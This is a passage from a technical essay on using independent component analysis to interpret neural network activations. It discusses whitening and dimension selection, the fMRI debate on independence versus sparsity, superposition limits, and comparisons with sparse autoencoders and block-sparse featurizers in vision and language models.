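Whitening also has the drawback of magnifying the weakest directions most, because it divides each principal direction by its standard deviation. Ahnouch and Elaachak show for image and text embeddings that if k of d directions are strong, their share of the average squared length after whitening is exactly k/d, since every direction then contributes equally. They set k to the embedding's effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions it actually uses.

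| Embeddings | Strong directions | Share before whitening | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 95 of 768 | 66% | 12% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, captions | 67 of 768 | 69% | 9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 68 of 512 | 67% | 13% |
| SigLIP, images | 73 of 768 | 66% | 10% |
| DINOv2, images | 205 of 768 | 69% | 27% |

The directions that accounted for a third of the squared length before whitening account for between 73% and 91% of it afterward. ICA is then applied in this whitened space, where all directions have equal variance, including those that were weak before.

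The weak directions contain some signal. Ahnouch and Elaachak used the whitened length to tell MS-COCO photographs from other kinds of images. With the smaller CLIP model, the weak directions alone reached an AUROC of 0.896, while the strong ones scored 0.414, worse than guessing. But much of this signal is the overall scale that the weak directions share, and no rotation can turn a shared scale into separate components.

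Estimating the weak directions is also harder. Suppose that all 2,304 directions of a layer had a true variance of one, and that we estimated their variances from 32,768 independent activations, the number Sarawatula and Klindt used to whiten Gemma. The estimates would still range from about 0.54 to 1.60, by the Marchenko–Pastur law for random covariance matrices. Whitening would then stretch the directions with the lowest estimates too far. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens or image patches resemble each other.

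### How many directions to keep

The usual remedy is to keep only the strongest principal directions before the rotation, which requires choosing how many to keep. This choice matters, for example, in a hypothetical 100-unit layer where one direction carries a strong feature, one carries a weak feature, and the other 98 contain only noise.

| | Strong feature | Weak feature | Each noise direction |
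|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the feature | 4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Variance from noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Whitening multiplies scores by | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Share of all variance before whitening | 79.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Share after whitening | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The right choice is to keep two principal components. Keeping only one permanently discards the weak feature, even though 80% of the variance along its direction is signal. If all 100 are kept, 98% of the variance after whitening comes from the noise directions.

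The noise does more harm when there is less data. Suppose the weak feature is on for 10% of inputs, which gives it an excess kurtosis of 5.1, or about 3.3 once the noise is mixed in. With 2,000 activations and all 100 directions, an axis aimed at a single typical activation has an excess kurtosis of about 4.7, so ICA that maximizes kurtosis could well select that axis instead of the feature. With 200,000 activations, the excess kurtosis of such an axis falls to about 0.05, and the feature stands out clearly.

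A common rule is to keep enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance. It works badly in this layer because it selects directions by their total variance, when it should select them by how much of that variance is signal. A target of 75% keeps only the strong feature, 80% happens to keep both features, and 90% keeps both but adds 48 noise directions.

A softer option is to add a constant to every variance before dividing. Sarawatula and Klindt add a very small constant for numerical stability. In the example, adding 0.05 would leave the strong direction with a variance of 0.99, the weak one with 0.5 and each noise direction with 0.17. This keeps the weak feature and limits the noise, but the data are no longer exactly white. The true components may therefore not be perpendicular, and a pure rotation may miss them. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest combining whitening with a separate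 step that removes noise.

Published studies have chosen how many directions to keep in different ways. Nelson and colleagues kept every direction in the microscopy experiment. *Beyond the Vocabulary* kept 740 out of as many as 4,096, to match its number of photographs. Liu and Han halve the number each time FastICA fails to converge, so a Gemma layer would go from 2,304 directions to 1,152, then 576. Convergence at a smaller size doesn't show whether the discarded directions contained features.

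For vision encoders the choice is especially hard because the heavy tails lie mostly in the weak directions. A strict cut-off removes much of the non-Gaussianity that ICA needs, while a loose one keeps the noise and the shared scale. A researcher could instead run two slightly different crops of each photograph through the encoder, correlate their scores along each principal direction, and keep the directions with high correlations, whatever their variance. In the made-up layer, if the noise differed between crops and the features did not, the correlation would be nearly 1 for the strong feature, 0.8 for the weak one and 0 for the noise. This test would also discard any feature that cropping changes, such as an object's position in the picture.

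## Are the components independent, or only sparse?

ICA returns a full set of components whether or not the data contain independent sources. It looks for the rotation that makes the components least dependent, but they may still depend on each other a good deal, and the output doesn't show how much.

The usual contrasts also reward sparseness. Kurtosis does so directly. With the variance fixed at one, the average log cosh of the scores is lowest when most scores are near zero and a few are very large. An algorithm that minimizes this average will find sparse scores even if they depend on each other. A zebra component could therefore be sparse and easy to interpret while depending heavily on a component for grass.

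### A wheel and a road

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 photographs show a wheel and 100 show a road. If the two were independent, we would expect only one photograph to show both. Suppose also that a network has one direction for wheels and another for roads, that each feature is either on or off, and that the activation contains nothing else. The table gives the scores after whitening the activations and applying the rotation with the highest total kurtosis, for two amounts of overlap.

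| Photograph shows | 20 with both: component A | 20 with both: component B | 80 with both: component A | 80 with both: component B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a wheel | 10.1 | −1.1 | 5.2 | 15.8 |
| Only a road | −1.1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | −15.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

When 20 photographs show both wheels and roads, the two occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, yet ICA separates them well. The only visible flaw is that a road without a wheel slightly lowers the wheel score, because the scores have to be uncorrelated.

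When 80 photographs show both a wheel and a road, ICA gives one component for street scenes and another that contrasts lone wheels with lone roads. ICA switches to these components when about half of the wheels appear with a road. Using log cosh instead of kurtosis gives the same components in both cases.

The network is the same in both cases, and only the photographs differ. ICA components therefore describe a network together with a set of inputs, and a different collection of photographs can change them.

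### The dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists argued about whether ICA components are independent or only sparse long before anyone applied ICA to modern networks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often use ICA to split the recordings into spatial maps, each with its own time course. The maps are supposed to be independent across voxels, but there is no physical reason they should be.

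Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009) that the method works because the maps are sparse. Sparsity and independence are hard to tell apart, since sparse maps that barely overlap are always nearly independent. In the example with wheels and roads, the difference between independence and no overlap at all is one photograph in 10,000.

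To separate independence from sparsity, the researchers mixed pairs of artificial 100 × 100 pixel maps, each with a rectangle of active pixels on a noisy background. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the picture, so the maps were independent if the overlap covered exactly 3%. The two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, failed on one independent pair. When the researchers moved one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped, the maps became dependent and both algorithms succeeded. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded whatever the overlap.

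Daubechies and colleagues also scanned three people while they watched two flashing wedges on a disk. Each wedge covered a third of the disk, and the researchers varied how much the wedges overlapped. Making the wedges independent helped little, if at all. Including more of the brain outside the area that responded to the disk usually helped, and also made the maps sparser. They concluded that new methods for fMRI should aim for sparseness directly.

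Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They pointed out that a source is the whole map, including its background. In the cases where the algorithms failed, the distribution of values across the whole map had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. The standard settings of both algorithms are designed for heavy-tailed distributions, so their failure was to be expected.

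They then drew independent sources with the same distributions and tried four algorithms. One was a version of Infomax for flat distributions, and another, ICA-EBM, adapts to distributions of many shapes. The table shows the average error, where zero is perfect and anything below 0.1 counts as good.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, standard | Infomax, flat | ICA-EBM |
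|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA and standard Infomax did best on the very large active areas, which fill nearly the whole picture and so are the least sparse by the 2009 paper's definition. ICA-EBM did well on all four.

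The reply explains the failures convincingly and accounts for the scanner result at least roughly. By the formula for on-off features, a map that is active in a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of −1.5. Adding inactive voxels raises it to zero and then makes it strongly positive, which suits the standard algorithms.

But the very large active areas are weaker evidence against sparseness than they seem. When nearly every pixel is active, the few background pixels become the outliers, so after centring most values are close to zero and a few are far from it. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparseness depends on which value counts as zero, and that researchers normally centre fMRI data. In centred data, having heavy tails is nearly the same as being sparse.

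The new simulations also used only independent sources, so they can't show that independence is necessary. Calhoun and colleagues accept that ICA can sometimes separate dependent sources and say that specialists already knew this. Independence still mattered somewhat in the original simulations, where FastICA's errors on medium and large rectangles were smallest when the rectangles were independent.

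Each side is therefore right about a different question. ICA does search for the least dependent components, as far as its contrast function can measure dependence. But whether it finds the intended components depends largely on the shape of their distributions, and it can find them even when they are quite dependent. In *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity*, Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Tülay Adalı, who also co-wrote the reply, propose a compromise. They say that complete independence can be too restrictive in practice, and they add sparseness to ICA for fMRI.

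### Speech and music in the auditory cortex

A later fMRI study shows that components can be useful even without strong evidence that they are independent. *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* (Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott, 2015) measured how strongly 11,065 voxels in and around the auditory cortex of ten people responded to each of 165 everyday two-second sounds.

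A voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it may mix several groups of neurons with different preferences. The researchers modelled each voxel as a weighted sum of a few response profiles. They whitened the data and then rotated it to maximise negentropy. They estimated negentropy directly from histograms instead of using a contrast such as kurtosis.

Six components explained more than 80% of the variation that could be reproduced between scans. Four of them mostly followed acoustic properties, such as low or high frequencies and pitch. The fifth responded to speech, at least as strongly to foreign languages as to English, the listeners' native language. The sixth responded to music. Of the 30 sounds that activated it most, 28 were music and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone. The algorithm had no information about what the sounds were or where the voxels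 lay.

In this study, the weights had to be non-Gaussian across voxels, not across sounds. A component could respond to every sound and still qualify if only a few voxels had large weights for it. With neural networks, researchers usually look for scores that are non-Gaussian across inputs instead. The closest equivalent of the brain study would be to look for response patterns that have large weights in only a few of a network's units.

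The weights of all six components were sparse and skewed. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest this is because neurons that respond to similar stimuli lie close together, so each group affects only a small share of the voxels. Such clustering gives a reason to expect the weights to be sparse, but not to expect them to be independent.

They also checked whether requiring uncorrelated weights had shaped the result. A second algorithm assumed sparse, skewed weights but allowed them to be correlated, and it found very similar components. The speech and music components are therefore unlikely to be products of that requirement.

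A test with new sounds also supported the components. The researchers cut speech and music into 30-millisecond pieces and rearranged them, which preserves the short-term sound but destroys the longer structure. Eight of the original listeners heard both versions. Scrambling reduced the speech component's response to speech and the music component's response to music, but made little difference to the four acoustic components.

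The music component was much more selective than any group of voxels. Even the voxels with the most weight on it also had substantial weight on the pitch component, so the preference for music would have seemed weak in individual voxels. Researchers look at directions in a network instead of single units for the same reason.

In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) tested the finding with electrodes placed on or in the brains of 15 patients. They played the same 165 sounds and analysed 272 electrodes. They replaced ICA with a method that required responses to be positive, sparse and smooth over time.

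They again found separate components for speech and music, along with a new one that responded almost only to singing with instrumental music. Its response to this singing was larger than the sum of its responses to speech and instrumental music, so it was not simply a mixture of the two. Together, the electrode components could predict more than 95% of the explainable variation in the fMRI speech and music components, but the fMRI components could not predict the song component.

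The preference for song also appeared in seven individual electrodes, so it was not an artifact of the decomposition. A separate fMRI study had also found the music component. Both findings support the original result well, although all three studies come from the same research group.

The later study also shows that the data can contain a property for which the method finds no component. When Norman-Haignere and colleagues left out the three patients who had song-selective electrodes, their statistical method no longer found a song component. A direct search for a combination of electrodes that responds to song still found one. Their music component also responded somewhat to speech, whereas the direct search produced a music component that did not. A component can therefore be an imperfect version of a cleaner direction in the same data.

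### The dependence that remains

The dependence that ICA leaves between components can be informative. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured it in 300-dimensional word vectors for about 254,000 words. For two components with scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ, they calculated

mean(Sᵢ² Sⱼ²)

which is one if the components are independent, since each has variance one. It is higher if the two tend to be far from zero on the same words. Ordinary correlation can't show this, because it is zero for every pair of ICA components.

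Many pairs scored well above 1. The components for food and beer scored 1.93, for example, whereas the food component and one for people such as statesmen and astronomers scored 0.99. The components for genetics and chemistry scored 2.32, and the words that contributed most, including "ribose" and "biosynthesis", belong to both subjects. The top six words account for only about 5% of the excess over 1, so a few extreme words don't explain the high score.

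To test the link between dependence and meaning more systematically, Oyama and colleagues took 100 components and gave the language model GPT-4o mini the top five words of each. The model then judged which of two other components was closer in meaning, the one most dependent on the first or one from the least dependent 30%. It chose the dependent one 69% of the time and the other 27%, and could not decide 4% of the time. When the comparison used the fifth most dependent component instead of the most dependent, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

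More dependent components therefore tend to be closer in meaning, but the relationship is weak. The judgements of meaning come from a language model that was given only five words per component, and the test covers only one kind of word embedding. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for a vision model, though it would take little compute to run on components that have already been fitted.

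For images, the right baseline can be higher than 1. If all directions share a scale with variance V, as they largely do in the encoders in Ahnouch and Elaachak's study, every pair scores about 1 + V even if nothing else connects the two directions. The study's estimate of V for photographs in the larger CLIP model gives a baseline of about 1.14 along the weak directions. Only scores clearly above that would suggest a specific link between two components.

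A score of 2 may also reflect only a small departure from independence. Two on-off features that each occur in 1% of photographs score about 2 if they appear together in 2 photographs out of 10,000, instead of the 1 expected if they were independent. In the wheels-and-roads example, the components score 15.7 when 20 photographs show both and 27 when 80 do.

### What a label may claim

If independence fails, a label such as "wheel" can still correctly describe the inputs that score high on a component, even if some wheels do not score high. With 80 shared photographs, the top photographs for component B all show a lone wheel, so an annotator might well label the component "wheel". But component B scores zero on the 80 photographs that show a wheel with a road, which make up four fifths of all the photographs of wheels.

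The label also doesn't guarantee that changing the component changes only what the label names. Setting component B to zero for a photograph with a lone wheel leaves an activation containing half a wheel and half a road, a combination the network never produced for any real photograph in the example. The edit works much better with 20 shared photographs, where setting the wheel component to zero removes the wheel and changes the road feature by only about a tenth of its normal strength.

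To check a label, researchers should therefore look for inputs that contain one related feature without the other, such as wheels without roads and roads without wheels. The top examples may not help, because they may all show the usual combination. The pairs of components with the strongest remaining dependence indicate which features to separate first. If the collection has too few photographs that separate the features, a label for the combination, such as "street scene", is safer than a label for only one part of it.

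## Can ICA find enough features if a network has more features than dimensions?

ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it finds at most 768 in a 768-unit layer. A network that has to describe any photograph could plausibly use many more features than that. Many researchers think networks store more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

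### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units and has to represent zebras, buses and pizzas, each of which appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others. The layer can represent each with a vector of length one, 120 degrees from the other two.

The excess kurtosis is then about 47.5 in every direction, so ICA can't use kurtosis to choose between rotations. With log cosh, ICA lines up one component with one feature, which forces the second component to be perpendicular to that feature.

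| Photograph shows | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a zebra | 8.2 | 0 |
| Only a bus | −4.1 | 7.1 |
| Only a pizza | −4.1 | −7.1 |
| A bus and a pizza | −8.2 | 0 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 |

Component B merges buses and pizzas, and it fails to detect either when they appear together. ICA could just as well have singled out buses or pizzas instead of zebras, so another run may return different components. Measured by log cosh, component B is even further from a normal distribution than component A, so its non-Gaussianity can't be used to detect the merger.

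An annotator who labels the two ends of each component separately could still tell the three objects apart here, but this at most doubles the number of features. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA can find at most 2,304 components, which have 4,608 ends. The public autoencoder for the same layer has about 16,000 features.

There is also a limit on how well any linear score can follow a feature. Suppose N independent features, each with variance one, share d dimensions. After whitening, each feature i lies along some vector vᵢ, and the covariance matrix is

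v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_N v_Nᵀ = I

Adding up the diagonal entries on both sides shows that the squared lengths of the vectors sum to d. The correlation between a feature and its best linear score equals the length of the feature's vector, so the squared correlation averages d/N. In the example this average is 2/3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. With ten times as many features as dimensions, it is 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. This limit applies to any weighted sum of the units, whether ICA or another method chose the weights.

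### What a threshold adds, and what it costs

A sparse autoencoder avoids both limits by learning more directions than dimensions and setting low scores to zero. In the two-unit layer, a zebra scores 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, so setting negative scores to zero correctly leaves only the zebra score.

A photograph of a bus and a pizza is harder, because each object's score interferes with the other's and both come out at 0.5 instead of 1. A slower search for the sparsest combination of non-negative scores finds the correct scores for every photograph with one or two of the objects, which no weighted sum followed by a cut-off at zero can do.

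Training such dictionaries can take a lot of compute and storage. Liu and Han point out that Gemma Scope involved training hundreds of autoencoders, saving about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 20 million gigabytes) and using over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The million activations for an ICA fit to one Gemma layer take up about 9 gigabytes. These storage figures are not directly comparable, since Gemma Scope covers many layers and more than one model.

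Autoencoders for vision models need less data, but they have their own reproducibility problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of autoencoder on DINOv2 with different random seeds, using over 250 million tokens. The average cosine between the best-matched directions from two runs was only about 0.5. They took this to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappeared, but the average would be the same if most concepts reappeared only approximately. Older dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. Keeping every learned direction close to a weighted average of real activations made the autoencoders about as stable as the older methods.

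### The case for sparse coding

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer sparse methods. It builds on Reizinger and colleagues' theorem that a perfectly trained classifier recovers the factors behind its images up to a linear map. If there are more factors than dimensions, this map superimposes them. Sparse coding, which rebuilds each activation from as few dictionary entries as possible, should then separate them.

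For example, adding a vision transformer's activations for a generated picture of an elephant and one of a pink ball gave a result close to its activation for a picture showing both. Ten further examples gave a similar result, but adding the raw pixels did not.

The separation step relies on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N features are active at once, M dimensions are enough when M exceeds a constant times

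K log(N/K)

If we ignore the constant in the bound, a layer with 768 dimensions could hold 100,000 features as long as no more than about 110 were active at once. Superposition could therefore be very efficient in principle, though the bound does not show that any network uses it this way.

The steps do not fit together perfectly. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors, but the argument for sparse coding needs fewer dimensions than factors, a mismatch that Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also places the factors on a sphere, where they are usually all active. Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, but in practice researchers have to learn them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is a shortcut that cannot always recover the best sparse code, as the photograph with a bus and a pizza showed.

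ICA can handle feature directions that are not perpendicular, because whitening can make them perpendicular. It has difficulty only when there are more of them than dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a real layer has. Counting the features in a large autoencoder doesn't settle the question, because researchers choose the size of its dictionary and it may split one feature into several.

### Refitting ICA, or enlarging it

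Liu and Han present ICA as a first look that can show which layers are worth analyzing with a larger dictionary, and they accept that it cannot replace one. They also suggest refitting it to different datasets, which takes little compute. This can partly get around the limit on components, because features that never occur in a dataset don't take up any. If the two-unit layer were given only photographs without pizzas, ICA would separate zebras from buses exactly. A researcher interested in chest X-rays could likewise use every component for X-rays. However, somebody has to match and label the components again for each dataset.

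Another option is overcomplete ICA, which keeps the model x = As but allows more sources than dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that classical ICA needs an extension for this and point to work by Lewicki and Sejnowski from 2000. The matrix A then has more columns than rows and no inverse, so even someone who knew A could not compute the sources with a single matrix W. They would have to estimate the sources separately for each activation. If the sources follow a Laplace distribution and the activations contain Gaussian noise, the most probable sources are those that minimise

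‖x − As‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |s_N|)

where λ depends on the amount of noise. This is the same quantity that sparse coding minimises. Overcomplete ICA of this kind therefore solves nearly the same problem as a sparse autoencoder, and it gives up much of the simplicity that makes ordinary ICA attractive. Liu and Han list it as future work. Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or still has a lot of room to improve.

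### How far the two sets of directions agree

If ICA recovered a subset of an autoencoder's features, each component would closely match one of them. Liu and Han used cosine similarity to find the closest feature to each component. Among the components in their human audit, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three language models, with a range of about 0.1 to 0.75. The best match among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically be about 0.15, so most components overlap with the autoencoder's features far more than chance would predict, and a few overlap no more than chance would predict.

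A component and an autoencoder feature can behave similarly even when their cosine is moderate. The GPT-2 component for "after" has a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest autoencoder feature, and that feature was the autoencoder's most active one on the component's top example. But for the component with the lowest cosine in each model, the nearest feature was inactive.

Superposition could explain some of the moderate cosine similarities. A component that blended five perpendicular features equally would have a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them. Liu and Han didn't test this. They also didn't search in the other direction, from each autoencoder feature to its nearest component, which would show how many of those features ICA misses.

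Because the two methods partly overlap, each can help to check the other's labels. One Gemma feature had the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement", while annotators had labelled the matching ICA component as female-centred narrative. The feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms, 77 when the sentence was about a man, and 41 when it was about a man who likes cars and football. Gender clearly affects the feature but is missing from the public label.

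### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

Researchers have studied vision encoders far more thoroughly with sparse autoencoders than with ICA. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. They described about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. In a blind test, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features more interpretable than single units in every layer.

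Features in the early layers respond to colours, lines and corners, and those in later layers respond to things like animals' foreheads. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits within a single patch. Other features respond to position in the picture, and ICA also found position features in vision-language models. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, partly because some of their features represent abstract things like the narrow space between two objects.

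Kim and colleagues also tested whether a small set of features could account for the network's score for the correct class. Averaged over sets of different sizes, autoencoder features preserved 94% of the score in the model trained on labelled photographs and 82% in CLIP. Single units chosen by the same method preserved 61% and 32%. The autoencoder features therefore matter to the network's output. No study has shown this for ICA components in a vision encoder. But because the comparison was with single units, the results don't show that autoencoders would do better than ICA.

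Interpretability also depends on the network. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people where an autoencoder feature was active in nine photographs and asked them to click where it would be active in a new one. They analysed answers from 377 people, some of whom described features in words instead of clicking. On a scale where chance is 50, the vision transformer trained on labels scored 86. DINOv2, SigLIP, DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and CLIP, all of similar size, scored between 71 and 80. Networks whose features are active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher, while performance on other tasks made no difference.

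People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although they agreed least about what those features represent. An annotator's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, and this probably applies to ICA components too. Since all the features came from autoencoders, the scores also partly reflect how well each autoencoder suited its network.

### Direct comparisons on images

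Nobody seems to have asked people to judge both carefully fitted ICA components and autoencoder features from the same encoder of everyday photographs. ICA has mostly been used as a quick baseline, as in the 2023 study by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues that favoured K-means.

The most detailed comparison, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026), uses two models of satellite data, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Each model summarises a year of satellite observations as one vector for every 10-metre square of land. The vectors have 64 and 128 dimensions respectively, and the main autoencoders had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors better than ICA, PCA or non-negative matrix factorisation.

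This result was almost inevitable because the autoencoder can choose a different 16 features for every square, whereas ICA had to use the same few components everywhere. With standard FastICA software, 16 components span the same space as the first 16 principal axes, so the ICA rotation doesn't affect the reconstruction. It would be fairer to fit all the components and keep the 16 largest scores for each square.

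Benson and colleagues compared each feature with 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland. On AlphaEarth, 88% of autoencoder features matched at most one group (most matched none), while the typical raw dimension matched 12. But in a control experiment, an autoencoder with random, fixed output directions gave similarly selective features. Learning the directions mainly improved reconstruction, leaving one-eighth as much variance unexplained.

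So a threshold can make features look selective even when their directions are arbitrary. A comparison between ICA and an autoencoder should therefore apply a similar threshold to the ICA scores and include an autoencoder with random directions. Otherwise, an advantage that comes from sparsity may look like an advantage of the learned directions.

### Features that need several dimensions

Both methods assume that each feature has one direction, which doesn't suit a feature that a network represents as a circle, such as the orientation of a curve. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many features, each for a narrow range of angles.

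A different problem for ICA is that it can split a circular feature into two arbitrary components. Suppose a curve appears in 1% of inputs, at any angle with equal probability, and the network represents the angle as a position on a circle. Every direction in the plane of the circle then has an excess kurtosis of 147, so ICA would probably put two components in the plane, but at an arbitrary angle. Both would look like excellent components because of their high kurtosis, and another run could return a different pair. The remaining dependence between them would reveal the problem, because the average product of their squared scores would be 50, compared with 1 for independent components.

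*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes block-sparse featurizers, which work like sparse autoencoders but switch whole blocks of directions on and off together. The length of a block's vector of scores shows how strongly a feature is present, and the pattern of scores shows which version. In InceptionV1, a single block covered curves at every angle, which earlier work had divided among many units or autoencoder features.

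On DINOv3, the blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. One block, for example, responds to arches, and its scores change smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top.

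That conclusion may be too strong, because a block can also hold several unrelated features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the method on artificial data with known straight and curved features. Some blocks combined up to three straight features, and some curved features were split between two blocks. But the best block still explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for a standard autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's features afterwards by which were active together raised the autoencoder's figure to as much as 65%.

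ICA has had its own version of this idea since 2000, when Hyvärinen and Hoyer introduced independent subspace analysis. It divides the components into groups and lets those within a group depend on each other, while making the groups as independent as possible. For a group with scores y₁, …, y_b, a common version minimises the average of

√(y₁² + … + y_b²)

over whitened data. Rotating the axes within a group leaves this length unchanged, so the method looks for the plane of the circle without having to choose axes inside it. On photographs, it found groups that respond to an edge whatever its phase, much like the complex cells of the visual cortex.

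Independent subspace analysis requires the researcher to set the group sizes in advance, and the groups' dimensions can't add up to more than the layer's. If every feature in a 768-unit layer took three dimensions, the method could find at most 256 features, while Goodfire's featurizer for DINOv3 had about 32,000 blocks. A researcher who doesn't know the group sizes could run ordinary ICA first and then group the components that remain strongly dependent. This would take little compute to try on a vision encoder, but it would not raise the limit on the groups' total dimensions.
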